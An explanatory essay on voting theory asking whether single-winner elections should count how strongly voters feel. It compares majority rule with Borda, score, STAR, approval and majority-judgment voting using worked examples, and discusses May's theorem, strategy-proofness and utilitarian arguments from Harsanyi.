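# Should a Single-Winner Election Count How Strongly Voters Feel? Lukewarm Majorities and Passionate Minorities

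## What is the conflict between many mild supporters and fewer passionate ones?

A single-winner election, such as a mayoral race or a referendum, fills one post or picks one option from several. Nearly all public elections of this kind count every supporter equally, however much each one cares. Social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, also has a method that adds up how much every voter stands to gain or lose from each result. The two methods can produce different winners when many voters mildly prefer one candidate and a smaller number strongly prefer another.

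Suppose 100 voters are choosing between two candidates, A and B. Sixty prefer A, and each would gain 1 unit if A won. The other 40 prefer B, and each would gain 2 units if B won. Assume a unit means the same thing for everybody. A wins 60 to 40 if we count voters, but B wins 80 to 60 if we add up their gains.

The units here are utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a voter, on a scale meant to capture intensity, or how strongly the voter prefers one candidate to another. The 60 are a lukewarm majority who only slightly prefer their candidate, while the 40 are a passionate minority who strongly prefer a different one. B has the highest total utility across all voters, which makes B the utilitarian winner.

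A is the favourite of more than half the voters, and the majority criterion requires such a candidate to win. A is also the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The term comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French founder of voting theory, who thought this candidate should win. With two candidates there is only one head-to-head vote, so the majority's favourite is always the Condorcet winner. With three or more, the Condorcet winner may not be the favourite of a majority.

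How strongly the minority must feel for the two counts to disagree depends on its size. Suppose the majority makes up a share p of the voters and gains m per person, while the minority gains s per person. The minority's candidate has the higher total when (1 − p) × s is greater than p × m, or equivalently when s/m is greater than p/(1 − p). For a 60–40 split this threshold is 1.5, so the 40 voters above, who care twice as much, exceed it. For a 51–49 split it is about 1.04, so a minority that cares only slightly more than the majority has the larger total. For a 90–10 split, the minority must care more than nine times as much.

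*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) compares majority voting with utilitarian choice in a population where each voter has a utility between 0 and 1 for each option, on a scale that allows comparison between people. Majority voting picks B over A when more than half of the population has u(B) greater than u(A). Utilitarian choice picks B when the average of u(B) exceeds the average of u(A). Majority voting therefore depends only on which option each voter prefers, while utilitarian choice also depends on how strongly they prefer it. A published result of 60 to 40 shows only how many voters prefer each candidate, so either candidate could be the utilitarian winner.

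### From preferences to ballots

Election officials see only ballots, which record part of a voter's opinion but not the utilities themselves. A ranked ballot records only the order in which a voter places the candidates. On a rated ballot, the voter gives each candidate a separate score, grade or approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* makes the same distinction, noting that some ballots carry information, such as intensity, that cannot be worked out from a ranking.

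In the 60–40 electorate, a ranked ballot can show only whether a voter prefers A to B or B to A, so every method that uses ranked ballots elects A. These methods can elect different winners only when there is a third candidate. *The "Majority criterion" and Range Voting*, by Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for score voting (also called range voting), gives an example with 100 ballots on which voters score each candidate from 0 to 99.

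| Voters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 99 | 50 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 99 | 10 |

The 51 have the milder preference, though they are far from indifferent. They rate X 49 points above Y, while the 49 in the other camp rate Y 99 points above X, so the ratio of strengths is close to the 1 to 2 of the first example.

Smith wanted to illustrate score voting. The other results below follow if the same people, with the same opinions, honestly fill in each method's ballot.

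| Method | Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each voter names one candidate and the most votes wins | X 51, Y 49, Z 0 | X |
| Instant runoff | Voters rank; the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out and those ballots move to their next choice, until somebody has a majority | X 51, Y 49, Z 0 in round one | X |
| Condorcet methods | Voters rank; a candidate who beats every rival head to head wins | X beats Y 51–49 and Z 51–49 | X |
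| Borda count | Voters rank; candidates earn points for position and the highest total wins | X 102, Y 149, Z 49 | Y |
| Score voting | Voters rate each candidate on a numerical scale and the highest total wins | X 5049, Y 7401, Z 490 | Y |
| STAR voting | Score voting, then an automatic runoff between the two top scorers | X 51, Y 49 in the runoff | X |
| Majority judgment | Voters grade each candidate and the best median grade wins | X 99, Y 50, Z 0 | X |
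| Approval voting | Voters approve as many candidates as they like and the most approved wins | X 51, Y 49 if the X camp approves only X; X 51, Y 100 if it also approves Y | X or Y |

### What the ranked methods use

Plurality ballots let each voter name only one candidate. In Smith's electorate, they record that 51 people like X best and 49 like Y best, but leave out everything else, including that the 51 think Y is half as good as X and that all 100 voters prefer Y to Z.

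The other three methods at the top of the table use different parts of the same ballots, 51 ranking X, Y, Z and 49 ranking Y, Z, X. Instant runoff (also called ranked-choice voting, the alternative vote or the Hare rule) counts lower choices only after a candidate is eliminated. X has a majority of first choices, so the count ends without using anyone's second or third choice.

Condorcet methods use the full ranking, since each ballot counts in every pairing. But in each pairing a ballot counts only as one vote for whichever candidate it ranks higher, however far apart the two are. Here X wins, because a candidate who is the first choice of more than half the voters beats every rival head to head. A candidate can also beat every rival without being the first choice of a majority. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 21 voters rank four candidates, and a candidate with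 only 6 first choices beats the three rivals by 13 to 8, 11 to 10 and 14 to 7, with a different majority in each pairing. Plurality would elect a rival with 8 first choices whom the other 13 voters all rank last, and the Borda count would elect the rival who lost by a single vote. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner, meaning no candidate who beats every rival. If three voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 2 to 1. Condorcet methods differ in how they settle such a cycle.

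The Borda count is the exception among the ranked methods because it elects Y. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. X gets 102 points from its 51 first places. Y gets 98 points from its 49 first places and 51 from the second places that X's supporters give it, for a total of 149. The Borda count doesn't use voters' scores, but the number of places between two candidates on a ballot is a rough substitute for the distance between their scores. The 51 X supporters rank Y directly behind X, so each gives X a one-point lead over Y, while the 49 Y supporters rank Z between Y and X, so each gives Y a two-point lead over X.

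That stand-in depends on who else is running. Without Z on the ballot, each first place is worth 1 point, so X wins by 51 to 49, even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y and every voter had placed Z below Y. Smith's totals for X and Y would be the same with or without Z, as long as voters kept their scores for X and Y unchanged.

None of these ballots records how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. As Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) point out in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, a voter's second choice on a strict ranked ballot might be nearly as good as the favourite or nearly as bad as the last choice. Kahng, Latifian and Shah, in *Voting with Preference Intensities*, study a ballot that records some of this information. Voters rank the candidates and may also flag neighbouring pairs where their preference is especially sharp, for instance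 between a second choice and a third. The ballot shows where the large gaps are but doesn't put a number on them.

### What the rated methods use

Score voting adds up the scores each candidate receives. The 51 voters who prefer X score X at 99 and Y at 50, which gives X an advantage of 51 × 49 = 2499 points. The 49 who prefer Y score Y at 99 and X at 0, which gives Y an advantage of 49 × 99 = 4851 points, so Y wins by 2352. With the other scores unchanged, X would win only if the 51 scored Y at 3 or lower. With Y at 3, X wins by 5049 to 5004; with Y at 4, Y wins by 5055 to 5049. Voters rank the candidates the same way in both cases, so any ranked method would treat the two electorates identically.

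The 7401 points do not prove that Y is the utilitarian winner. The 60–40 example stipulated the voters' utilities, whereas Smith's numbers are scores on ballots. Their sum equals total utility only if a point stands for the same amount of benefit on every ballot and voters report their feelings honestly. Both conditions are open to doubt, and voters may have reason to exaggerate.

STAR voting, short for "score then automatic runoff", asks voters to score each candidate from 0 to 5 stars. The two candidates with the most stars go to a runoff, where each ballot counts as one vote for whichever finalist it scored higher, or as no preference if it scored them equally. Wolk and her co-authors describe the method in detail, and some of them advocate it. Wolk runs the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for some of the methods their article compares. If Smith's ballots are converted to the five-star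 scale, the 51 voters give X 5 stars and Y 2 or 3, depending on rounding, and the 49 give Y 5. X then has 255 stars and Y has 347 or 398. Both reach the runoff, where the size of the gap between scores no longer matters, and X wins by 51 to 49.

STAR uses intensity to choose the finalists and head counts to choose between them. The majority's favourite can still lose by not reaching the final. Suppose the 51 voters give X five stars and both Y and Z four, while the 49 give Y five, Z four and X none. The totals are 449 for Y, 400 for Z and 255 for X. X is eliminated, and Y beats Z in the runoff by 49 to 0, with the other 51 ballots showing no preference between them.

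Voters give verbal grades under majority judgment, from something like "Excellent" down to "Reject", where Smith uses numbers. This change doesn't affect the result here, provided 99 and 50 become different words, because a median depends only on the order of the grades. X receives 49 zeros and 51 scores of 99, so X's median is 99. Y's median is 50 and Z's is 0. (A further rule separates candidates with equal medians.) When more than half the voters give a candidate the same grade, as the 51 do for each candidate here, that grade is the median whatever the other voters choose. X's median would still be 99 if the 49 had given X 90 instead of 0. Voters can use the full range of grades, but the minority's grades have no effect in this electorate.

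Approval voting uses the coarsest rated ballot, on which voters either approve a candidate or leave the space blank. Voters approve the candidates who meet their threshold of acceptability. Smith's scores don't determine that threshold, so the table has two answers. A voter in the X camp who is content with anyone above 40 approves Y, and one who wants at least 60 does not. Y starts with 49 approvals, so if three of the 51 also approve Y, Y wins by 52 to 51. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a voter's ranking and set of approved candidates are related, but neither can be derived from the other. An approval ballot that marks both X and Y doesn't record which one the voter prefers.

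### Do rated methods break the majority criterion?

X is the favourite of 51 voters but loses under the Borda count and score voting, and perhaps under approval voting too. Nobody disputes that the Borda count fails the majority criterion, since its ballots are rankings, more than half of them put X first, and X loses. Electowiki's *Majority criterion*, an entry in a wiki on election methods, names Borda as the notable exception among ranked methods, nearly all of which satisfy the criterion. People disagree about whether rated methods satisfy it, because "favourite" may refer to what voters prefer or to what they mark on the ballot.

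*Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) defines a majority winner as a candidate whom more than half of voters rank first. It defines a voting rule as a method that takes all voters' rankings and returns one or more winners. Score voting does not fit this definition because ballots with the same rankings but different scores can elect different candidates. To test whether score voting always elects the majority winner, somebody first has to decide where the rankings come from.

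Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, defines a majority by voters' preferences. He assumes that every voter has a strict order of preference among all the candidates, whatever the ballot asks for. An "absolute majority paradox" occurs when more than half of the voters place a candidate first and that candidate loses. Approval voting, score voting and majority judgment can all produce this paradox. In his example for approval voting, 51 of 100 voters rank the candidates a, b, c, another 48 rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If everybody approves their top two, b wins with 100 approvals to 51 for a.

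The other two methods fail in his examples with only two candidates on the ballot, which no other method in his survey can do. In the first example, five voters score x and y from 1 to 10, and the candidate with the higher average wins. Three voters dislike both candidates and give x a 2 and y a 1. The fourth gives x a 3 and y a 10, and the fifth gives x a 10 and y a 7. Candidate y wins with an average of 4.0 to x's 3.8, although four of the five voters prefer x. The majority judgment example has three voters, who grade the candidates from A (worst) to H (best). They give x the grades B, C and H, and y the grades A, F and G respectively. Two of the three prefer x, but y wins because its median grade is F and x's is C.

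The majority criterion gives different verdicts when it is applied to the ratings on the ballots rather than to which candidate voters prefer. Electowiki describes a separate "majority criterion for rated ballots", under which a candidate must win if a majority gives that candidate, and no one else, the highest possible rating. In its example, 51 voters give A 1 point out of 5 and 49 give B the full 5. The ordinary criterion requires A to win, because 51 voters prefer A. The rated version allows either to win, because the 51 did not give A the top rating. The rationale is that voters who give their favourite less than the top score have chosen not to use the ballot's full weight. Under the rated version, Felsenthal's two-candidate examples are not violations either, since only one voter in each gives x the best available mark.

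Majority judgment satisfies the rated version. If more than half the voters give X the top grade, X's median is the top grade, and a rival with no top grades from those voters must have a lower median. Approval voting also satisfies it, because if 51 of 100 voters approve only X, no rival can get more than 49 approvals. In Felsenthal's approval example, the 51 voters approved both a and b, so their ballots did not show a as their sole favourite. Lists of methods that meet the majority criterion therefore differ on whether to include approval voting, depending on which version of the criterion the compiler used.

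Score voting can't be defended this way on Smith's own ballots, because the 51 voters gave X the maximum of 99 and Y only 50, yet Y won. The same is true of STAR in the example where X fails to reach the runoff, since the 51 voters gave X five stars and no one else more than four.

Smith accepts that score voting fails the usual criterion and prefers a variant, which asks whether a majority with a common favourite *can* elect that candidate. Under score voting it can. If the 51 voters in the majority give X 99 and everyone else 0, X gets at least 5049 points, while any rival can get at most 4851 from the other 49 voters. The variant requires only that the majority have this power, even if its members choose not to use it. Smith and Electowiki both note that members also need to know they are a majority to use it safely. If the X camp turns out to have 49 members instead of 51, giving every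 other candidate 0 means it has no say in which of them wins.

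## Why should a majority win even when it hardly cares?

In the 60–40 election, A has more supporters, but B has the larger total gain. Anyone who thinks A should win needs a reason to count voters and ignore how much they gain. The best-known reason comes from a theorem about fairness.

### May's theorem

Kenneth May, an American mathematician, proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that meets a few simple conditions. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, writes each voter's preference as a number: 1 if the voter prefers A, −1 if the voter prefers B and 0 if the voter is indifferent. A voting rule takes the list of numbers and returns A, B or a tie. May required the rule to return exactly one result for every possible list, and to have three other properties.

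- Anonymity: if voters exchange ballots with one another, the result stays the same. Only the number of 1s, 0s and −1s matters.
- Neutrality: if every voter reverses their preference, the result reverses too, and a tie remains a tie.
- Positive responsiveness: if a candidate is winning or tied, and one voter moves towards that candidate while nobody else changes, the candidate wins outright.

Majority rule meets these conditions, and *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) contains a short proof that no other rule does. Suppose first that 100 voters split 50–50 and some rule elects A. If every voter changes sides, neutrality makes B the winner. But the split is still 50–50, so anonymity makes A the winner. The rule can't elect both, so it must return a tie.

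Now suppose some rule lets B win or tie when 60 voters prefer A and 40 prefer B. By neutrality and anonymity, A must then win or tie when 40 voters prefer A and 60 prefer B. But if 20 voters in the original electorate switch from A to B one at a time, the first switch makes B the outright winner, because B was already winning or tied, and B stays the winner through the other 19. B then wins outright with 40 voters for A and 60 for B, which contradicts the requirement that A at least tie at that split. So A must win 60–40. The same reasoning works for any lead and any number of indifferent voters.

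May showed in a follow-up note that none of the conditions is redundant. For each condition, Hansen gives a rival rule that breaks it but meets the others.

| Condition the rule breaks | Rule |
|---|---|
| Exactly one result | Majority vote, but a tie adopts both options |
| Anonymity | Majority vote, but one voter's ballot counts twice |
| Neutrality | A needs more than twice as many votes as B, a two-thirds majority |
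| Positive responsiveness | An option wins only if everybody votes for it; anything else is a tie |

May's theorem does not address how strongly voters feel, because its ballots record only 1, 0 or −1. An A supporter who would gain 1 unit if A won and a B supporter who would gain 2 if B won are each recorded as a single mark. The ballot format removes the difference between them before any of the fairness conditions apply.

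Score voting meets similar conditions on ballots that record how strongly voters feel. If two voters exchange ballots, the totals stay the same. If every voter swaps the scores of A and B, the totals swap too. If A is ahead or tied and one voter raises A's score, A wins. Felsenthal's five-voter example, in which y beats x on average score although four of the five prefer x, therefore breaks none of these conditions. The theorem shows that majority rule is the fair way to count ballots that record only which candidate each voter prefers. It leaves open whether ballots should record more.

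May's theorem is also of little help in elections with three or more candidates. May thought that a group's choice from a larger set could be built up from its choices between pairs. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive, meaning that a group that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. In a Condorcet cycle, they aren't. Arrow added that plurality and the Borda count also satisfy May's conditions when there are several candidates. In Smith's electorate of 51 and 49, plurality elects X and Borda elects Y, so the conditions can't settle which of the two should win. Additional conditions can narrow the choice, and for three candidates, *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* uses them to arrive at Minimax, a Condorcet method that elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.

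A defender of majority rule therefore still has to explain why ballots should leave out intensity. The moral objection to counting it is that strength of feeling has no rightful claim on the result. The practical objection is that strength of feeling does matter, but no ballot should try to measure it, because voters would misreport it or losers would refuse to believe the reports. A ballot on which people honestly reported how much they cared would answer much of the practical objection, but not the moral one.

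### Equal votes

The moral case usually starts from political equality. Iain McLean, a political scientist, argued in 1991 that if a Condorcet winner exists and somebody else takes office, the votes for the person elected have counted for more than the votes for the Condorcet winner. If B wins the 60–40 election, each B vote has counted at least one and a half times as much as an A vote, only because B's supporters feel more strongly.

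Advocates of rated ballots reply that McLean has picked one kind of equality out of several. Under score voting every voter gets the same scale, and each of the 60 was free to use all of it. Utilitarians also treat people equally, by giving a unit of benefit the same weight whoever receives it. Each side can say that it counts everyone equally, but they disagree about whether to count a person's choice or what that person stands to gain.

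Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, make the idea of equal votes precise for ranked ballots with a condition they call Preferential Equality. Suppose two voters both rank x immediately above y. The condition requires that if one of them switches to ranking y immediately above x, the effect on the result is the same whichever voter switches, so their preferences for x over y count equally.

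Instant runoff fails this test. Ding and colleagues imagine an election between a Democrat, a moderate Republican and a more extreme Republican:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | Democrat | Moderate | Extreme |
| 3% | Democrat | Extreme | Moderate |
| 32% | Extreme | Moderate | Democrat |
| 28% | Moderate | Extreme | Democrat |

The moderate has the fewest first choices and drops out, and the extreme Republican then beats the Democrat 60 to 40. Suppose 3% of voters, all of whom rank the Democrat first, come to prefer the moderate to the extreme Republican. No first choices change, so the result stays the same. But if an equal number of the extreme Republican's supporters change their minds in the same way, the moderate has 31% of first choices and the extreme Republican 29%. The extreme Republican drops out, and the moderate beats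 the Democrat 60 to 40. The two groups are the same size and changed the same opinion, but only the second could change the winner. Ding and colleagues found that similar violations were possible in many real political elections.

Score voting fails the same test more obviously. If a voter who gives x 99 and y 0 swaps the two scores, the gap between the candidates' totals changes by 198 points. If a voter who gives them 60 and 50 does the same, it changes by only 20. Supporters of score voting intend this, because they think a voter with a stronger preference should have more effect.

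Preferential Equality gives the lukewarm majority only limited support, partly because it does not guarantee victory to a majority's favourite when there are three or more candidates. The Borda count satisfies it but can pass over a majority's favourite, as it does in Smith's electorate. Plurality and instant runoff always elect a majority's favourite, but both violate Preferential Equality.

Ding and colleagues also allow exceptions that depend on intensity. They consider a designer who wants to maximize total utility and somehow knows that every voter's gap between first and second choice is larger than any voter's gap between second and third. That designer has a reason to give more weight to a switch at the top of the ballot. They think fairness and equal respect support the axiom when nobody has such information. Their argument therefore depends partly on not knowing how strongly voters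 feel, and an honest rated ballot would supply some of that information.

Thomas Schwartz, whose 1986 discussion Ding and colleagues cite for arguments against counting intensity, would not count it even if everyone knew how strongly each voter felt. He denied that the purpose of collective choice is to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, and thought it had worthier purposes, including spreading power widely, limiting its abuse, bringing more ideas into decisions and allowing power to change hands in an orderly way. He also thought that a rule favouring intense preferences would favour people who are "bigoted, greedy, meddlesome". He saw no reason to give people extra influence because they feel strongly about how their neighbours live.

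The objection works best against such preferences about other people's lives. But people also feel strongly because a decision may cost them their home or their livelihood, and counting heads ignores the strength of their feelings too. Schwartz's purposes don't all favour majority rule either. Rated ballots would also spread power widely and let it change hands, though they would not give the zealot and the indifferent voter the same effect on the result.

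A related argument treats a vote as a share of power instead of a piece of information. If elections existed only to discover what people want, a random tenth of adults could vote on everyone's behalf, with almost the same result and at lower cost. Many people would think the other nine-tenths had lost something they were entitled to. This is a good reason to give everybody a vote, but a weaker reason to give everybody an equal effect, since the people left out of the sample would have no say, whereas a lukewarm voter with a rated ballot has as much say as he chooses to use.

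### Honest votes

In a two-candidate majority vote, a voter who prefers A never gains by voting for B, because the switch can't turn a defeat for A into a victory and may turn a victory into a defeat. Majority voting between two candidates is therefore strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

Rated ballots can give voters a reason to exaggerate. *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) gives the example of a voter who thinks well of both candidates and would honestly grade x at 8 and y at 7 on a ten-point scale. Grading them 10 and 1 instead gives x a better chance of winning.

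A different scale wouldn't solve the problem. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if a rule is strategy-proof and almost never ends in a tie, the winner can depend only on voters' rankings. In Smith's electorate, Y wins if the 51 supporters of X honestly score Y at 4. They can elect X by writing 3 instead, which doesn't change anybody's ranking.

The general proof follows the same pattern. Suppose a rule elects different winners in two electorates with identical rankings but different strengths of feeling. We can turn the first electorate into the second by changing the reported strengths of one group at a time, where each group consists of all the voters who share a ranking. At some step the winner must change, say from P to Q. The voters who changed at that step share a ranking, so they all prefer Q or all prefer P. If they prefer Q, they would gain by reporting the new strengths when they really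 held the old ones. If they prefer P, they would gain by reporting the old strengths when they really held the new ones. Either way, voters can gain by misreporting, so a strategy-proof rule can't produce different winners from the same rankings.

May assumed that ballots contain only preferences, and this result gives a reason for that assumption. Combined with anonymity and neutrality, it leads back to majority rule. Suppose a rule uses only rankings and elects B when 60 voters prefer A and 40 prefer B. By neutrality and anonymity, it must elect A when 60 prefer B and 40 prefer A. But then 20 of B's 60 supporters could pretend to prefer A. The ballots would show 60 for A and 40 for B, and B would win. Any rule that lets the smaller side win in this way gives people a reason to vote for the side they oppose. Dasgupta and Maskin also show that the result still holds when only very small groups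 can coordinate their lies.

The argument is harder with three or more candidates. Dasgupta and Maskin's *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008) starts from five conditions. Two are anonymity and neutrality. A third, decisiveness, means here that the rule nearly always picks a single winner. The Pareto property requires that y does not win if everybody prefers x to y. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the winner stays the same if a losing candidate withdraws.

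They illustrate independence with 100 voters, of whom 47 rank the candidates x, y, z, w; 49 rank them y, z, x, w; and 4 rank them w, x, y, z. Plurality elects y, with 49 first choices to 47 for x, but if w withdraws, x wins by 51 to 49. The Borda count also elects y, but it elects x if z withdraws. Head-to-head majority voting elects x whether or not w and z run, because 51 voters prefer x to y.

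No rule meets all five conditions for every possible set of preferences, a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Majority rule fails when preferences form a cycle, because then it has no winner. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore ask which rule meets the conditions for the widest range of preferences. They prove that whenever some rule meets all five for a given range, majority rule does too. If that rule disagrees with majority rule within the range, majority rule also meets all five for some other range where that rule does not.

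It is easy to imagine ranges of voter rankings without cycles. If voters place candidates on a line from left to right and prefer those closest to themselves, no cycle can occur. In the American presidential election of 2000, a voter whose favourite was Al Gore might have ranked either Ralph Nader or George W. Bush second, but probably not Pat Buchanan, who stood further to the right than Bush. Cycles also can't occur if every group of three candidates includes one whom nobody ranks second among the three. Polls before the 2002 French election suggested that nearly everybody ranked the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last of the three main contenders.

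Majority rule is also strategy-proof in such elections. Suppose x beats everyone head to head, and a group of voters tries to make y win by misreporting their preferences. They must all prefer y to x, or they would have no reason to take part. Their honest ballots therefore already count for y against x, and lying can't add to y's total in that contest. Lying might create a false cycle among the other candidates. In their later paper, Dasgupta and Maskin handle this by choosing at random from the smallest set of candidates who each beat everyone outside it, and the liars still don't gain. They also cite a study of more than 1,500 races for the Australian House of Representatives between 1993 and 2019, which found a Condorcet winner in every one.

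Dasgupta and Maskin exclude approval and score voting by allowing only rankings in their 2008 paper and by requiring strategy-proofness in their 2020 one. By their own account, both methods satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that condition doesn't rule out intensity. The case against rated ballots therefore rests on how much honest voting is worth. In the 60–40 election, all 100 voters vote honestly under majority rule, but the candidate with the smaller total benefit wins. A utilitarian may prefer a method that sometimes gets exaggerated ballots if it picks the better candidate more often.

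Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, takes it as obvious that intensity matters and that the best candidate is the utilitarian winner. He would judge voting methods by how often they elect that candidate when voters behave strategically, instead of by the conditions they satisfy when everyone is honest. In his models, strategic voting makes the utilitarian winner more likely to win under all the common methods he has studied, because candidates with broad support attract more strategic votes. This doesn't help B's 40 supporters, though, because nobody gains by voting strategically in a majority vote between two candidates. He also doesn't recommend putting intensity on the ballot. He notes that score voting would always elect the utilitarian winner if scores matched utilities, but very few theorists expect them to match because the method is so easy to manipulate.

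### Will the losers accept the result?

If A wins by 60 votes to 40, B's supporters can check the count. If B won instead by 80 units to 60, A's supporters would have to believe that B's supporters really did care twice as much, and a recount couldn't confirm that. Since B's supporters gain by overstating how much they care, A's supporters would have reason to be suspicious even if everybody had been honest.

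Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, describes a less idealistic argument from the judges James Fitzjames Stephen and Oliver Wendell Holmes, that a dominant majority will get its way whatever the law provides, so the law should let it do so with as little conflict as possible. But the size of a group is an imperfect guide to its strength. Forty people prepared to strike, protest or disobey may be harder to overrule than sixty who barely care.

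Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, think the cooperation of people with different preferences matters for this reason, and they consider a system unstable if it gets less cooperation than it could. They still reject the idea that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. They also quote the political theorist Henry Mayo, who conceded in 1960 that, when the problem is put in such artificial terms, letting a bare, lukewarm majority overrule a passionate minority of almost the same size would offend common sense and fair play. According to Kendall and Carey, Mayo's only defence was that such a division would not arise, except perhaps with "alienated or permanent" minorities. Robert Dahl, whose 1956 book had raised the problem, doubted that anybody would defend majority rule in every such case.

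Whether minorities are permanent is central to McGann's argument in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004). He claims that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other system, because it gives that minority the best chance of overturning a bad decision. He mainly compares it with supermajority rules, which require, say, a 60% or two-thirds vote to change the law. Many people regard these rules as a safeguard for minorities.

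McGann considers the worst decision a voter could be stuck with, meaning one that no large enough coalition including that voter would replace. Raising the number of votes needed makes some decisions harder to overturn and none easier, so the worst decision that can become locked in stays as bad or gets worse. Someone who didn't know which side they would be on, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, would therefore choose the lowest threshold that still gives definite results, which is a simple majority.

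One of his examples has eight voters. Three want policy a, three want b and two want c, and each prefers policies closer to their own. If five votes are enough to change the policy, there is always some change that five voters would support, and the two c voters can join either larger group to make a majority. If a change needs six votes, compromises between a and b can't be overturned, and the c voters lose their influence. If it needs seven, no policy between the three positions can be overturned once it is in place. The higher threshold protects whoever benefited from the existing policy.

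McGann also thinks that majority rule deals with intensity without measuring it. He rejects special protection for minorities who say an issue is vital to them, because nobody can check the claim and every minority would have a reason to make it. But in a parliament that decides many issues, a minority can support other groups on issues it cares little about in return for their support on the one it cares about most. A group that loses one vote may also join the winning coalition on a later one.

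Much of this depends on there being several issues and shifting coalitions. A mayoral election fills one office, so the 40 supporters of B have nothing to trade with the 60 supporters of A, and a cohesive majority could beat them again at the next election. McGann accepts that majority rule on a single issue gives an unsatisfactory result when the issue is vital to the minority and the majority is fairly indifferent. His proof also doesn't address the case for weighing intensity, because it compares majority rule with rules that require a larger majority, not with methods that add up scores.

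Many democracies handle the hardest cases by not letting the majority decide them. *When Should the Majority Rule?* lists several ways to do this, including individual rights such as those in the US Bill of Rights, guarantees for ethnic or religious minorities, and federalism, which shields local majorities from national ones. California's Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in 2008, passed with 52.3% of the vote. Opponents challenged it in federal court, where judges struck it down without having to decide which side had felt more strongly.

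## Why should strength of support count?

Constitutional rights protect a minority only on the matters they cover. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the American political scientist Robert Dahl imagined an apathetic majority opposed to an intense minority, and asked whether a constitution or a voting procedure could protect the minority because it cared more.

James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution, feared that majorities would take away minorities' rights, and he relied on institutions that make it hard for a majority to act. People often credit these institutions with protecting intense minorities too. Dahl disagreed, according to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book. He thought that neither the Supreme Court's power to strike down laws nor the Senate solved the problem. Judges consider whether a law violates the Constitution, regardless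 of how strongly people object to it. The Senate, where every state has two seats, gives extra weight to people in small states, who may be the passionate minority on one bill and part of the lukewarm majority on the next. Dahl concluded: "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules."

He thought that society protects minorities better than institutions do, because if most citizens and politicians share basic values, they discard the most threatening policies before anybody votes. When two equal camps hold strong and opposite views, as before the American Civil War, he thought no constitution could resolve the conflict. But the checks he examined were not designed to measure how strongly people feel, and advocates of majority judgment have since offered its graded ballots as an answer to him.

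Kendall and Carey began their reply to Dahl with two couples, the Joneses and the Smiths, who have finished dinner and are deciding whether to play bridge, go to the cinema, listen to chamber music or sit and chat. Three of them have a preference but don't much care. Mr. Smith, who is exhausted and has listened to chamber music all afternoon, wants to chat and would go along with anything else only grudgingly. According to Kendall and Carey, some theorists would let Mr. Smith have his way even if the other three agreed on something else, on the grounds that this is fairer and less likely to start a quarrel.

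Either of these reasons can apply without the other. If Mr. Smith were famous for sulking, giving in to him might keep the peace without being fair. If he always hid his disappointment, overruling him might be unfair even though it would cause no quarrel.

Kendall and Carey care mainly about cooperation, so they doubt that opinion polls measure the intensity that matters in politics. Asking people whether they agree strongly or mildly doesn't show how they will behave if they lose. They also think ordinary voters can't reasonably be expected to predict how others will react to defeat. They prefer a process in which supporters and opponents of a change plead their case before a "jury" of people whom the issue doesn't affect. The three friends at dinner can judge for themselves, because they can see how tired Mr. Smith is and will have to spend the evening with him.

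### Adding up gains

Utilitarians have a reason to count intensity that doesn't depend on keeping the peace. Classical utilitarians hold that well-being consists in pleasure or happiness and that the best outcome has the largest total of it. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) credit the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham with popularizing this doctrine. They argue that later utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill took adding up well-being for granted, and that the economist John Harsanyi gave the first compelling arguments for it in the 1950s.

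In one argument in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi imagines someone choosing between two societies with an equal chance of being anyone in the society they choose. In the 60–40 election, this person has a 60% chance of gaining 1 unit if A wins, worth 0.6 on average, and a 40% chance of gaining 2 units if B wins, worth 0.8. The impartial choice is therefore B.

McGann also defended majority rule by imagining a person who doesn't know which side they will be on, but that person wanted only to avoid the worst outcome. The philosopher John Rawls reasoned similarly about justice. Harsanyi thought it irrational to decide this way, because it ignores how likely each outcome is. Anyone who assumes an equal chance of being any voter and wants the best result on average will count intensity, but a more cautious person may not.

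Harsanyi's other main argument starts from the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, in which the value of a gamble is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that if two gambles are equally good for every individual, they are equally good overall. It doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem by dividing fruit between Ann and Bob, but the main step works for any benefit.

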